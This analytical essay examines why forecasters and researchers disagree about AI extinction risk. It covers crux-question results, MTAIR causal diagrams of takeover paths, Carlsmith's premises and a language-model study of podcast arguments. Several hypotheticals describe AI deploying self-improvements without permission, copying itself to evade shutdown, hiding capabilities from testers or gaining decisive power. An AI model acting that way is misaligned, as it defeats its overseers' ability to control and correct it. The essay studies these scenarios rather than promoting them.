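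Wesley then tried to find the step that Blake thought was unlikely. Blake accepted that AI might become capable of causing extinction this century. Blake also said that today's safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time, and admitted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of about 0.1%. To see why Wesley was puzzled, suppose Blake had given a 50% chance to AI gaining this capability and a 50% chance to safeguards being insufficient. The chance of both would be 25%, so everything else extinction requires would need a probability of only 0.4% to bring the total down to 0.1%.

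The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be a fair description. Blake thought the complexity created by differences in people's politics, bodies and reactions to threats would slow a catastrophe and make it harder to complete. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Even if the future is too complicated to predict, Wesley saw no reason to expect humans to be fine in 99% of the unpredictable cases, because most random arrangements of the universe's atoms contain no humans.

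Blake and Wesley disagreed mainly about futures that neither of them could describe, in which Blake expected people to survive and Wesley did not. They disagreed little about the causes they could name. A causal diagram shows only the causes somebody has thought to include, so two people could accept every node and arrow in it and still have this disagreement. Wesley thought forecasting questions could not settle most of what divided them.

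## Whether the two groups thought the same events would raise or lower the risk

Blake and Wesley talked through their disagreement but could not find the step that divided them. In an appendix to the same study, Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many people in each group would become more worried about an existential catastrophe if the answer to each of the 37 crux questions were yes, how many would become less worried, and how many would not change their estimate.

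These counts are the closest available to a direct test of whether the two groups share links and signs. If an event would make someone more worried, their causal model probably links it to catastrophe with a positive sign. If it would make them less worried, the sign is probably negative, and if it would change nothing, there may be no link. The counts don't measure the size of each change, so a skeptic who would go from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a concerned participant who would go from 20% to 40%.

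These directions are inferred by comparing each participant's current estimate of the risk with the one they gave on condition that the event happened. Participants did not state the directions themselves. Because people revised their estimates over the weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data and code, lists a separate starting estimate for each question.

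### Counting the directions

The table below shows whether most people in each group would raise or lower their estimate, excluding those who would not change it.

| Direction if the answer is yes | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both groups more worried | 20 |
| Both groups less worried | 8 |
| Skeptics more worried, concerned group less worried | 5 |
| Concerned group more worried, skeptics less worried | 0 |
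| One group evenly split | 4 |

The two groups lean the same way on 28 questions. Some of these matches would happen by chance. Of the 33 questions without an even split, the concerned group leans towards more worry on 20 and the skeptics on 25. If their leanings were unrelated, one would expect them to match on

(20 × 25 + 13 × 8) / 33 ≈ 18

of the 33, so 28 is well above chance. It is still not very impressive, because many of the events are plainly ominous or plainly reassuring. Hardly anyone would be cheered by an AI killing 10,000 people. The groups are also tiny. Between five and eleven concerned participants and between seven and eleven skeptics answered each question, and three subjects appear twice in slightly different versions.

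The skeptics were much more likely to say that an event would make no difference. They left their estimate unchanged in 155 of 359 answers (43%), compared with 47 of 275 (17%) for the concerned group. No change was the majority answer among skeptics on 17 questions and among the concerned group on four. Majorities of both groups would move their estimates in the same direction on 28 questions if people who would not change theirs are excluded, but on only 15 if they are included.

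The two groups therefore seldom expected an event to move the risk in opposite directions. More often, the concerned group saw a link and most skeptics did not. But a skeptic whose estimate stayed the same may still have seen a link. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk at 3%. One question asked whether AI would be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030, and whether a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve gave this a 15% chance and would still put the risk at 3% if it happened. Eve may think that cyberattacks have nothing to do with extinction, that they matter too little to change a rounded estimate, or that improvements in security would offset the harm they do.

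Eight of the appendix's row labels also appear to be swapped in pairs. In the row labeled as a war between major powers, all seven concerned participants become less worried, but elsewhere in the study the group's median estimate is 40% with such a war and 19% without one. Swapping that label with the one for a set of American AI policies removes the contradiction. The swaps do not affect the totals above, and the counts below allow for them.

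### Three events

The two groups agree about the first event in this table. Mainly people in one group think the second affects the risk, and the groups appear to disagree about whether the third raises or lowers it. Each cell gives the numbers of people who would become more worried, less worried, and neither.

| Event | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| An AI improves on its own software and deploys the result | 8 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
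| A language model never describes violence | 0 / 8 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 7 |
| AI becomes a leading public worry | 2 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 3 |

The full self-improvement question is whether, by 2030, an AI will, without being asked, write software that is better than itself at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. If this happened, seventeen of the eighteen people who answered would become more worried, and none less worried. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be 0.21% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not, while the median concerned participant's would be 30% and 21%. The skeptics' estimate would change more in proportion. They differ from the concerned group mainly in giving the event a 2% chance instead of 10%.

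The question combines two alarming possibilities, an AI that speeds up its own development and one that acts without permission. Someone who fears only the first would give the same answer as someone who fears only the second, so what looks like a parametric disagreement may not be one.

The violence question concerns a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types, and still performs well at many tasks. Its developers would have to show this both by testing it against people trying to trick it and by solid theoretical reasoning. If this happened, all eight concerned participants would become less worried, and their median risk estimate would fall to 8%. They would see the event as a sign that people had learned to understand and control AI, though they cared little about violent text itself. One of them, Ume, thought such a model would require very advanced interpretability,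 meaning the ability to understand what happens inside it.

Seven of the nine skeptics would not react, probably because they doubt that a well-behaved language model is evidence of alignment. Most skeptics do accept that alignment lowers the risk. If experts found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, seven of ten skeptics would become at least slightly less worried and none would become more worried.

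The question about public worry involves a hypothetical Gallup poll, published on 1 January 2030, in which at least 15% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Most skeptics would become more worried about the risk given this result, while three people in the concerned group would become less worried and two more worried. If one of those three switched sides, the majority would reverse. But the concerned group's median risk estimate is higher if the public is worried (25%) than if it is not (20.5%).

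### How the same news can alarm one person and reassure another

Public worry is one of the five questions on which the groups lean in opposite directions. These are the others:

| Event | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven cyberattacks, and a breach that hurts a hundred people | 2 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 6 |
| Four published demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI | 0 / 3 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 6 |
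| Two AI disasters, the second larger (one-hour version) | 3 / 4 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 5 / 6 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 4 |

In all five cases the skeptics lean towards more worry and the concerned group towards less. In every case except the demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the concerned group's lean depends on one person. The consistent pattern is still surprising, because one might expect bad news about AI to alarm the concerned group more than the skeptics.

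The participants' comments suggest an explanation. A harmful event can raise the estimate of risk by revealing that AI is dangerous, but it can also lower the estimate by prompting people to act. Many participants recognized both effects. Riley, from the concerned group, thought a METR finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would make a good policy response more likely, but would also mean that powerful AI was arriving sooner. Riley did not know "how it all washes out". Blake, a skeptic, thought a limited warning shot might lower the risk if it raised enough alarm, but that real physical harm would suggest the expected safeguards were failing.

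Even if two people agree about both effects and their strength, the same event can raise one person's estimate of the risk and lower the other's. Suppose AI will turn out to be either dangerous or safe. The chance of a serious accident that serves as a warning is 50% if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. A dangerous AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if there was no accident, but only a 30% chance if there was, because people respond. The table compares two people who accept all these numbers and disagree only about how likely AI is to be dangerous.

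| Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe with no accident | Chance of catastrophe after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 42% | 29% |

An accident would raise the first person's probability that AI is dangerous from 1% to nearly 5%, which outweighs the benefit of the response. The second person was already almost sure that AI was dangerous, so the accident barely changes their probability, and the response matters more. The appendix would put the two on opposite sides even though they share every node, link and sign. Opposite reactions are therefore weaker evidence of a structural disagreement than they seem. Nobody in the study described their reasoning with numbers like these, but the example fits the direction of all five reversals.

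Instrumental convergence may be a case of this. The median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 14%. Ume, who thought such demonstrations would not be very difficult to produce, would barely react to them. They would surprise a skeptic more.

Spending an hour on a question could also change whether participants thought an event would raise or lower the risk. The question about two AI disasters asked whether AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, six in the concerned group would have become more worried if the disasters happened, and two less worried. In the one-hour version, three would have become more worried and four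 less, and the group's median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%. The longer version also included clarifications, for example that a terrorist attack would count if AI had made the weapon much more dangerous. Estimates from the concerned participants who answered the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

Part of the disagreement about economic growth comes from the question's rules. Vincent, who was in the concerned group, would put the risk at 60% if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year and at 14% if it never did, because AI that transforms the economy probably has much in common with AI that could destroy the world. Stella, who was in the same group, would put it at 1% with such growth and 20% without. She pointed out that the rules exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that counted would show that people had managed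 to control very powerful systems.

Stella treats the growth as evidence about the world in 2070 and doesn't think that growth itself makes AI safer. Ume reasoned the same way about the METR question, and would lower a 60% estimate to 3% if METR found that AI could evade shutdown. In Ume's view, a misaligned AI clever enough to evade shutdown would be clever enough to hide that ability, so an AI that let the testers see it would probably be aligned.

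The appendix is limited as evidence about causes because the institute asked for the risk "conditional on" each event, which could mean the effect of the event alone or everything one would learn from it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took it the second way, so they decline to say whether people thought an event was good or bad in itself. Two of the 28 matching questions are about superforecasters or alignment researchers changing their minds, which would be much more a sign of the risk than a cause of it.

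Among protective responses, the two groups agreed most clearly about regulation. If the American government adopted at least five of twelve policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, all eleven concerned participants and six of the eleven skeptics would become less worried, and the other five skeptics would not change their estimates. New rules could be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to need them, but apparently nobody thought this would outweigh the benefit. But if the government only required companies to test AI systems before deployment, five of seven concerned participants and seven of ten skeptics would not change their estimates.

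### Whether a more powerful AI has more reason to kill people

Participants also disagreed on the project's forum about whether one factor would raise or lower the risk. Pascal, from the concerned group, noticed that the skeptics thought AI was roughly ten times as likely to kill 60% of humanity as to kill 99.99%, while the concerned group thought the two were about equally likely. Pascal asked whether this difference came from beliefs about what AI would be able to do or about what it would want to do.

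Several skeptics said that greater power would make an AI more able to cause human extinction but give it less reason to. Ike asked why an AI able to kill most people would fear the survivors, especially if it was still growing more powerful. Kim, another skeptic, argued that a weak AI would have a reason to exterminate people, who might stop it, but would probably fail, while a very strong AI would probably succeed but have no need to try.

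Kim's argument can be put in a simple formula. Let s be an AI's strength, from 0 to 1. Suppose that it succeeds with probability s if it tries to exterminate people, and that it tries with probability 1 − s. The chance of extinction is then

s × (1 − s)

which is highest, at 25%, when s is 0.5. It falls to zero for an AI of unlimited strength. Pascal had been holding the AI's intentions fixed while varying its abilities. If the chance of trying is always 50%, the formula becomes 0.5 × s, and a stronger AI is always more dangerous.

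Kim and Pascal disagree about causal structure. In Kim's model, a more capable AI is less likely to want to kill people, and Pascal's model has no such link. Others in the concerned group gave reasons why a powerful AI might kill people even if it didn't fear them. Xander thought it would want the Earth's resources, and Riley thought people might die as a side effect of its building projects.

Pascal then asked Flint, a skeptic, to imagine that an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint agreed that this would change his estimate. Claire, also a skeptic, compared people to ants, which we mostly leave alone but might get rid of if it took so little effort. Greater capability thus reduces both an AI's need to kill people and the resources required to do it, and these two effects push the risk in opposite directions.

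Pascal and Flint could then work on a disagreement about quantities. Pascal suggested asking how much power AI would come to control. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be 66 times its present size, and Pascal thought extermination would probably still take more than 0.1% of the AI's resources unless it invented radical new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times its present size, and an AI could fairly probably do it within that limit.

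The skeptics believed that a very strong AI has less reason to kill, but progress in AI would not reassure them. The appendix includes five questions about AI writing reliable code, building a model car from instructions, solving famous mathematics problems, suddenly becoming far more efficient, and improving its own software. None of these advances would make any skeptic less worried. Kim's probability would rise from 0.02% to 5% if METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown.

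### Questions that run until 2030

Most of the questions run until 2030, and their answers could test whether people react as they said they would. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any remaining problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to judge whether AI supplied the key pieces of a solution.

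Although skeptics were less worried about AI, their median forecast in 2023 gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2030, compared with 10% among concerned participants. Seven of eight concerned participants said that such a result would make them more worried, while six of nine skeptics said it would make no difference. If participants react as they predicted, even a major advance in mathematics would do little to bring the two groups' views of the risk closer.

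Another question was whether an AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 33% chance and the median skeptic 19%. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, but five of the nine who answered said that an AI beating such a team would not change their estimate of the risk.

It is not publicly known whether the participants have changed their estimates since 2023, and their predictions of how they would change them may not be accurate. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the new political attention to AI.

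## Diagrams drawn to include rival views of AI risk

The causes and links the forecasters had in mind can be inferred only indirectly from their answers. Other researchers have tried to diagram the rival views directly. An early diagram, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), covers only AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves and then seize control from humanity. Its structure comes from the published literature, and it has no probabilities. Later diagrams were meant to include the views of people who doubt that AI will develop this way.

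### A map of disagreements

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram whose central boxes are questions on which AI safety researchers disagree. One is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing its goals without limit. An AGI is an AI at least as good as any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from questions like this to scenarios and research approaches.

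Someone who answers yes has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof of safety before anyone builds it. Someone who answers no might instead expect a large collection of AI services and hope to fix problems as they appear. People who find the question still too vague to answer can choose "defer". All three can use the same diagram because it includes the question without assuming an answer.

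The diagram covers disputes among AI safety researchers. Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial in that community, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A critic who rejects that thesis could not record the objection on the diagram. They also left out human misuse of AI and the question of when AGI will arrive. One reader suggested adding whether AI developers will be careful by default, and was told in reply that this was a real crux.

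Other readers asked about missing arrows. One thought an arrow should run from goal-directed AI to the failure to give an AI the intended goals. The reply was that this connection didn't seem strong enough to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weaker connections is a sensible way to keep a diagram readable, but it changes what a missing arrow means. Shachter called a missing arrow a strong assertion, but here an arrow may be missing only to limit clutter.

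### From an assumption about intelligence to a catastrophe

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to expand this map into a much larger software model, and published its first results in 2021. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team drew on an extensive literature review and on discussions with experts. The model is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. It consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows:

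| Module | Main question | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general assumptions | How hard is it to make a mind more intelligent? | How and how fast AI develops |
| Paths to HLMI | When will people build it, and by what method? | How suddenly AI improves |
| Takeoff | How fast will AI and the economy then grow, and will one project lead? | Alignment and the balance of power |
| Learned optimization | Will training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? | Whether people can correct the AI, and whether it seeks influence |
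| Safety research | Which research programs will succeed? | Alignment |
| Failure modes | How could a catastrophe happen? | The model's final outputs |

One path through the model starts with the assumption that improvements do not become rapidly harder as AI gets smarter. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the part of the project that covers the middle of this path, adds the assumptions that intelligence has no upper limit just above the human level and that progress depends mainly on intelligence, not on slow physical processes such as experiments. If all three hold once HLMI exists, AI systems doing AI research will cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation builds a better one, faster each time. An explosion in computer hardware is a separate route to the same node.

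An intelligence explosion makes the economy grow hyperbolically, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Rapid growth makes it harder for other projects to catch up with the leader and gives the leader more reason to keep its discoveries secret. One project may then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition.

*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which covers the end of the path, includes a way to estimate when a project might take over. The team assumes this has happened once the project produces more than half of the world's output, even if it never attacks or manipulates anyone. Suppose a project starts with 0.1% of world output and the rest of the economy stands still. It needs about ten doublings, which multiply its output by 1,024, to pass half. A ten-month lead is therefore enough if its output doubles every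 month, but it needs ten years if output doubles every year. The team treats half of world output as an upper bound on the share needed for a takeover, because people such as Napoleon gained power after starting with far fewer resources.

The path ends at a node called "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", which requires both that the leading project gains this advantage and that its HLMI is misaligned. Fast progress makes the advantage more likely. It also makes misalignment more likely, because people have less time to notice and correct a misbehaving AI. The original assumption about intelligence therefore affects the catastrophe node through both conditions.

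This model still has paths to catastrophe for someone who rejects the assumption. If many projects have similar power, three other outcomes are possible, which the team groups under "Loss of Control". AI systems might gradually lead civilization astray by pursuing poor substitutes for what people want. Many misaligned systems might together take power from humans. Or people might use AI that does exactly what they ask to compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value, which does not require misalignment. The model also has a node for people in the leading project who misuse an obedient AI, so it covers several dangers that Carlsmith left out.

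The team used four of the takeoff nodes to summarize the public positions of Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Hanson and an unnamed sceptic:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI jump suddenly around HLMI, even without improving itself? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Hyperbolically, with no significant doublings on the way | Hyperbolically, after doublings of about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
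| Will many projects have similar AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Hanson differ on all four nodes, but each position fits in the same table. This is some evidence that one set of nodes can represent their views on takeoff. However, the team filled in the answers from its own reading of their published work, so the table doesn't show that any of them would accept the arrows between the nodes.

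### Turning a disputed link into a number

Disagreement about takeoff speed is easier to include than disagreement about whether a link exists, because everyone agrees that the economy will grow at some rate. Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted that misaligned goals generally lead an AI to seek power, and MTAIR represents this doubt with extra nodes. In the diagram, whether an AI seeks influence depends partly on how strong instrumental convergence is in general and partly on how far HLMI meets the conditions for it, such as behaving like an agent. Someone who doubts the link can keep all the arrows and give these nodes a low probability.

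A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let H be the hypothesis that instrumental convergence applies to advanced AI. The table gives the chance that an AI seeks power:

| | AI is misaligned | AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 80% | 5% |
| H is false | 5% | 5% |

If H is false, misalignment makes no difference, which is what the diagram would show if it had no arrow from misalignment to power-seeking. H therefore works as a switch for that arrow. Somebody who is unsure can give H a probability w, and the chance that a misaligned AI seeks power is then

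0.80 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w)

The result is 72.5% when w is 90%, 12.5% when w is 10%, and 5% when w is zero, which is the same as for an aligned AI. Two people who disagreed about whether to draw an arrow can now express that disagreement as different values of w.

*Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks* describes including rival views in its diagrams as the team's default approach. The paper distinguishes fundamental disagreements, such as whether AI will be aligned by default or whether almost no possible AI is aligned, from ordinary differences in estimates, such as when superintelligence will arrive. The team plans to represent both as probabilities, partly because decision-makers should take unresolved debates into account.

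A diagram that includes rival views is useful for making decisions but may be misleading as evidence of agreement. Any structural disagreement becomes parametric if the diagram is large enough to contain both structures and a switch between them, yet the people who disagree may still want different experiments and policies. A switch also differs from an ordinary cause because nobody can intervene on it. A government can fund safety research, but it can't change whether instrumental convergence is true, only fund research that might find out.

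Many of MTAIR's arrows aren't causal. For example, one runs from the date when HLMI arrives to the number of breakthroughs it requires, because an early arrival would suggest that few were needed. This arrow runs from effect to cause. The team describes the arrows as showing probabilistic influence, so experts who accept them need not agree on what causes what.

### Carlsmith's argument beside outside views

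A later version of the project put Carlsmith's six premises into a working model that anyone could adjust online. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) treats his argument as an "inside view", which breaks an event down into the steps that would cause it. An "outside view" instead compares the event with others of a similar kind. The model includes five comparisons:

- what happened when more intelligent species displaced others;
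- how often arguments about human extinction have been right;
- how likely it is that this century is the most important in history;
- how accurate predictions about the distant future have been;
- how often people have overestimated new technologies.

Users enter probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, or choose his reviewers' estimates, and then judge how much risk the outside views imply. They also decide how much weight each view should get. Suppose the six premises imply a 5% risk and the outside views imply 1%. If the inside view counts three times as much, a simple weighted average is

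(3 × 5% + 1 × 1%) / 4 = 4%

This gives people like Blake, the skeptic who distrusted long theoretical arguments, a way to express that distrust without assigning an artificially low number to one of the steps. But the weight doesn't show what would prevent a catastrophe, and two people could give the outside view the same weight for different reasons.

The team also considered the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares about whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires several things to happen. It concluded that people should be uncertain about this too, and that one could in theory build both models and compare them. The 2023 version contains only Carlsmith's model. Averaging Carlsmith's original total of 5% equally with the 77.5% implied by Soares's illustration would give about 41%, which neither of them proposed.

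The choice of structure also affects how a spread of opinions looks in summary. Suppose catastrophe needs two steps, and for each step half of the experts say 10% and half say 90%, independently of their answer for the other. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as if everyone had said 50% for each step, but their median is 9%. If survival needs the two steps instead, the chances of catastrophe are 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%, with a mean of 75% and a median of 91%. Disagreement therefore lowers the median risk when catastrophe needs both steps and raises it when survival does. When the team added uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimates, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changed, so the team considers the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

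Participants in a workshop on the 2023 model also criticized its structure. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural step in some scenarios, such as one where people hand power to an AI that then gains resources legally. They wanted to split the premise about alignment difficulty into one about how likely people are to build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also thought the premises leave too little room for dangers not caused by power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's reviewers had raised similar points two years earlier, and adding outside views had not resolved them.

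### The interviews the team planned

The MTAIR team planned to start its consultations with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. Each expert would sort cards with AI safety terms into groups, adding missing cards or putting copies of a card in several groups if needed, and the interviewer would ask how the terms are related. The team wanted to compare the results across experts to find where their conceptual models differed. It would ask for probabilities only after that, perhaps from both specialists and generalist forecasters.

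The sorting exercise would have been a good test of whether experts share a causal model, because they would have had some freedom to choose their own nodes. When the team described the method, it had tried it only internally and had found no way to summarize the results except through long discussion. It is unclear whether outside experts ever did the sorting. Meyer's *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis on automating this work, lists structured expert interviews among MTAIR's methods for collecting probabilities. But the project's own account describes the interviews as a plan, and its 2023 model used the numbers that Open Philanthropy had already collected from Carlsmith's reviewers.

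### Extracting diagrams from text

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) estimates that each such model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work to build by hand and was hard to update afterwards. Meyer therefore proposes using a language model to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The language model first arranges a text's claims in an indented outline, listing the causes of each event beneath it. It then adds probabilities, and other software draws the network.

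A Bayesian network is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the node's probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing directly at it. The table for H above is an example, with H and misalignment as the parents of power-seeking. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product

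P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The network applies the chain rule of probability and assumes that each node depends only on its parents, so an expert who thinks an arrow is missing could reject the network.

Carlsmith's report seems easy to convert, since it already has six steps with a probability for each. One could make each premise a yes-or-no node and draw arrows to it from all the earlier ones. But the tables need many more numbers than he gives. The first node needs one probability, the second needs two (one for each value of the first), the third needs four, and so on:

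1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63

Carlsmith supplies six of these, each for the case in which every earlier premise is true. If each premise depended only on the one directly before it, the network would need 11 numbers, five more than Carlsmith gives. Some of the missing five are zero by definition, because AI systems can't take power if nobody has built them. Others require judgment, such as the chance of an existential catastrophe if humanity keeps its power. Meyer's chapter puts this chance at 0.1% in a sample entry, a number that does not come from Carlsmith's six estimates.

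Meyer reports that the system successfully extracted Carlsmith's argument and reduced weeks of work to minutes, but calls the extraction "imperfect" and its validation "preliminary". The chapter's own examples show why checking matters. The sample entry gives disempowerment a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 95% chance if disempowerment happens. Those numbers imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, but the entry states 5%. The chapter also restates Carlsmith's premises with different wording and different probabilities, which multiply to 6.4%, but again gives the total as 5%. These examples show that a network can look precise while misrepresenting its source, but they are illustrations rather than test results, so they don't show how often the software makes mistakes.

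Automatic extraction could still work better for studying disagreement than one diagram for everybody. A researcher could extract a separate network from each expert's writing and compare the networks, much as Cawson and colleagues compared their fire specialists' drawings. The researcher would have to decide when differently worded nodes mean the same thing, and check that the language model hadn't filled gaps in a text with familiar arguments from elsewhere. An expert's silence about a cause would also remain ambiguous.

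### What accepting an inclusive diagram would show

The builders of these diagrams mostly wanted to improve discussion. Cottier and Shah wrote that their map was neither comprehensive nor nuanced enough to capture everyone's views. The MTAIR team wanted to understand debates, not necessarily settle them, and asked readers to report views that its model left out. The 2023 article offers a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast as evidence that a shared model can help opponents. After years of deadlock, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations involved agreed on a plan. That dispute was over known options for existing structures, whereas experts on AI catastrophe disagree about systems that nobody has built.

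Yudkowsky and a committed skeptic could both accept the MTAIR diagram without agreeing on what causes AI risk, because each could assign probabilities close to zero to the nodes the other considers most important. Their acceptance would show that they understood each other's arguments, as the skeptical and concerned groups largely did after their debate. Some of the diagram's assumptions are also hard to reject because they are true by definition. At the final node, a project counts as misaligned only if it would cause an existential catastrophe once it had the power to. Thorstad, who argues that most misalignment would be mild, could accept that node and think it very unlikely.

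The diagram excludes some possibilities, several of which the team acknowledges. The "Loss of Control" section leaves out the chance that humanity temporarily loses control and then recovers. It also omits worlds with both aligned and misaligned AI systems, although rival AIs can stop a leading project elsewhere in the model. Aschenbrenner's main objection to Carlsmith was that competing AIs would restrain a rogue one, so the diagram represents that objection only partly, even though it was built to include rival views. The team also considers the section's logic too binary, since real outcomes would not fall so neatly into separate types.

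Adding these possibilities would enlarge a model that already had roughly 150 objects in its 2023 version, even though it covers only Carlsmith's argument, the outside views and the calculations that combine them. An interviewer could not compare a lay person's beliefs with all of it in one conversation. To make the model easier to read, the MTAIR team includes only the main cruxes and groups nodes into modules, so that a reader can begin with a simple overview. This works for a reader who can open each module, but it works less well as a reference model, because an arrow between two modules means only that something in one depends on something in the other. If a lay person said that competition between companies would make AI dangerous, an interviewer could not tell from the overview whether any expert had drawn that link.

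## Where experts' stated arguments part, in interviews and in a survey

In a long interview, experts can name their own causes instead of responding to ones that someone else chose for a diagram or questionnaire. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast have argued about AI. Fridman, a computer scientist, usually talks with a guest for two or three hours and asks for the reasons behind their views. A September 2026 revision of the study covers episodes 1 to 493.

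The guests include LeCun, Yudkowsky and the heads of several AI companies, but many are not AI experts. One pair in the study matches the film director Alex Garland with the political commentator Tucker Carlson. The results therefore describe a public debate in which experts play a large part.

### How the study extracts an argument

The language models first summarize each guest's views on AI, then turn the summary into arguments, each with one conclusion and its supporting premises. They sort the premises into five types. The examples below come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argued on the podcast that nobody can control superintelligent AI.

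| Type of premise | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | AI systems already behave in unintended ways |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligent systems will be unpredictable |
| Causal | One thing causes, influences or prevents another | A single failure could be fatal for humanity |
| Definitional | What a term means | Existential risk means that humanity is destroyed |
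| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | It would be bad for humanity to lose its power |

The models also add premises that a guest didn't state but the conclusion seems to need. In the study's first version, 96% of the arguments contained at least one added premise, and about half of all causal premises were added.

DeepSeek and Claude models did the work separately, and a GPT model compared their answers and made the final decision. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the arguments without reservation. This check did not cover the next stage, in which the models decide where two arguments conflict and what kind of conflict it is.

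The main evidence about that stage is how often the models agreed. For 86% of the pairs of arguments about existential risk, all three agreed on whether the two arguments conflict. DeepSeek and Claude had both found 74% of the specific conflicts on the final list. This is reasonable agreement, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Where optimists and pessimists first conflict

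The study has 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared 9,182 pairs with one conclusion of each kind and found a direct conflict in 82.0% of them. In the other 1,600 or more pairs, the guests took opposite attitudes without contradicting each other. For example, a guest who expects AI to help prevent pandemics need not disagree with one who fears that dictators will use it for surveillance.

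Two arguments can disagree at several points, and some disagreements follow from others. Truong and colleagues call a disagreement a root if it doesn't follow from any other. They compare each premise type's share of the roots with its share of the premises in the arguments. In the first version, LeCun's argument had 12 premises and Yampolskiy's had 31. Eight of these 43 premises were causal, so the expected share of causal roots for this pair was 8/43, or about 19%. The table gives the average over all conflicting pairs.

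| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +6.4 to +16.9 |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +11.1 to +19.0 |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | −23.5 to −15.6 |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −7.9 to −2.7 |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −3.9 to +1.5 |

The intervals account for each conclusion appearing in dozens of pairs. But they treat conclusions from the same guest as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

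The results for the first three types are also the most stable. In the first version, which covered fewer episodes and allowed only one root per pair, causal premises made up 37% of roots, forecasts 27% and current facts 19%. Definitional premises made up 17%, compared with 4% now, and moral ones 1%, compared with 11% now. It is therefore uncertain how often these guests disagree about definitions or values. The method can detect disagreements about values, though, since they make up 30% of the roots in arguments about AI and human relationships.

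Truong and colleagues cite the 2023 debate between concerned and skeptical forecasters as consistent with their findings. They found that people speaking in their own words disagreed most often about what causes what, which is the strongest evidence so far against a shared causal model.

However, the study's causal premises don't quantify how strong an influence is. Suppose two guests agree that guardrails reduce the risk from AI, but one thinks they work 95% of the time and the other 20%. In conversation, the first may say that guardrails will keep AI under control and the second that they won't. The models could record this as a causal conflict, although the disagreement is parametric.

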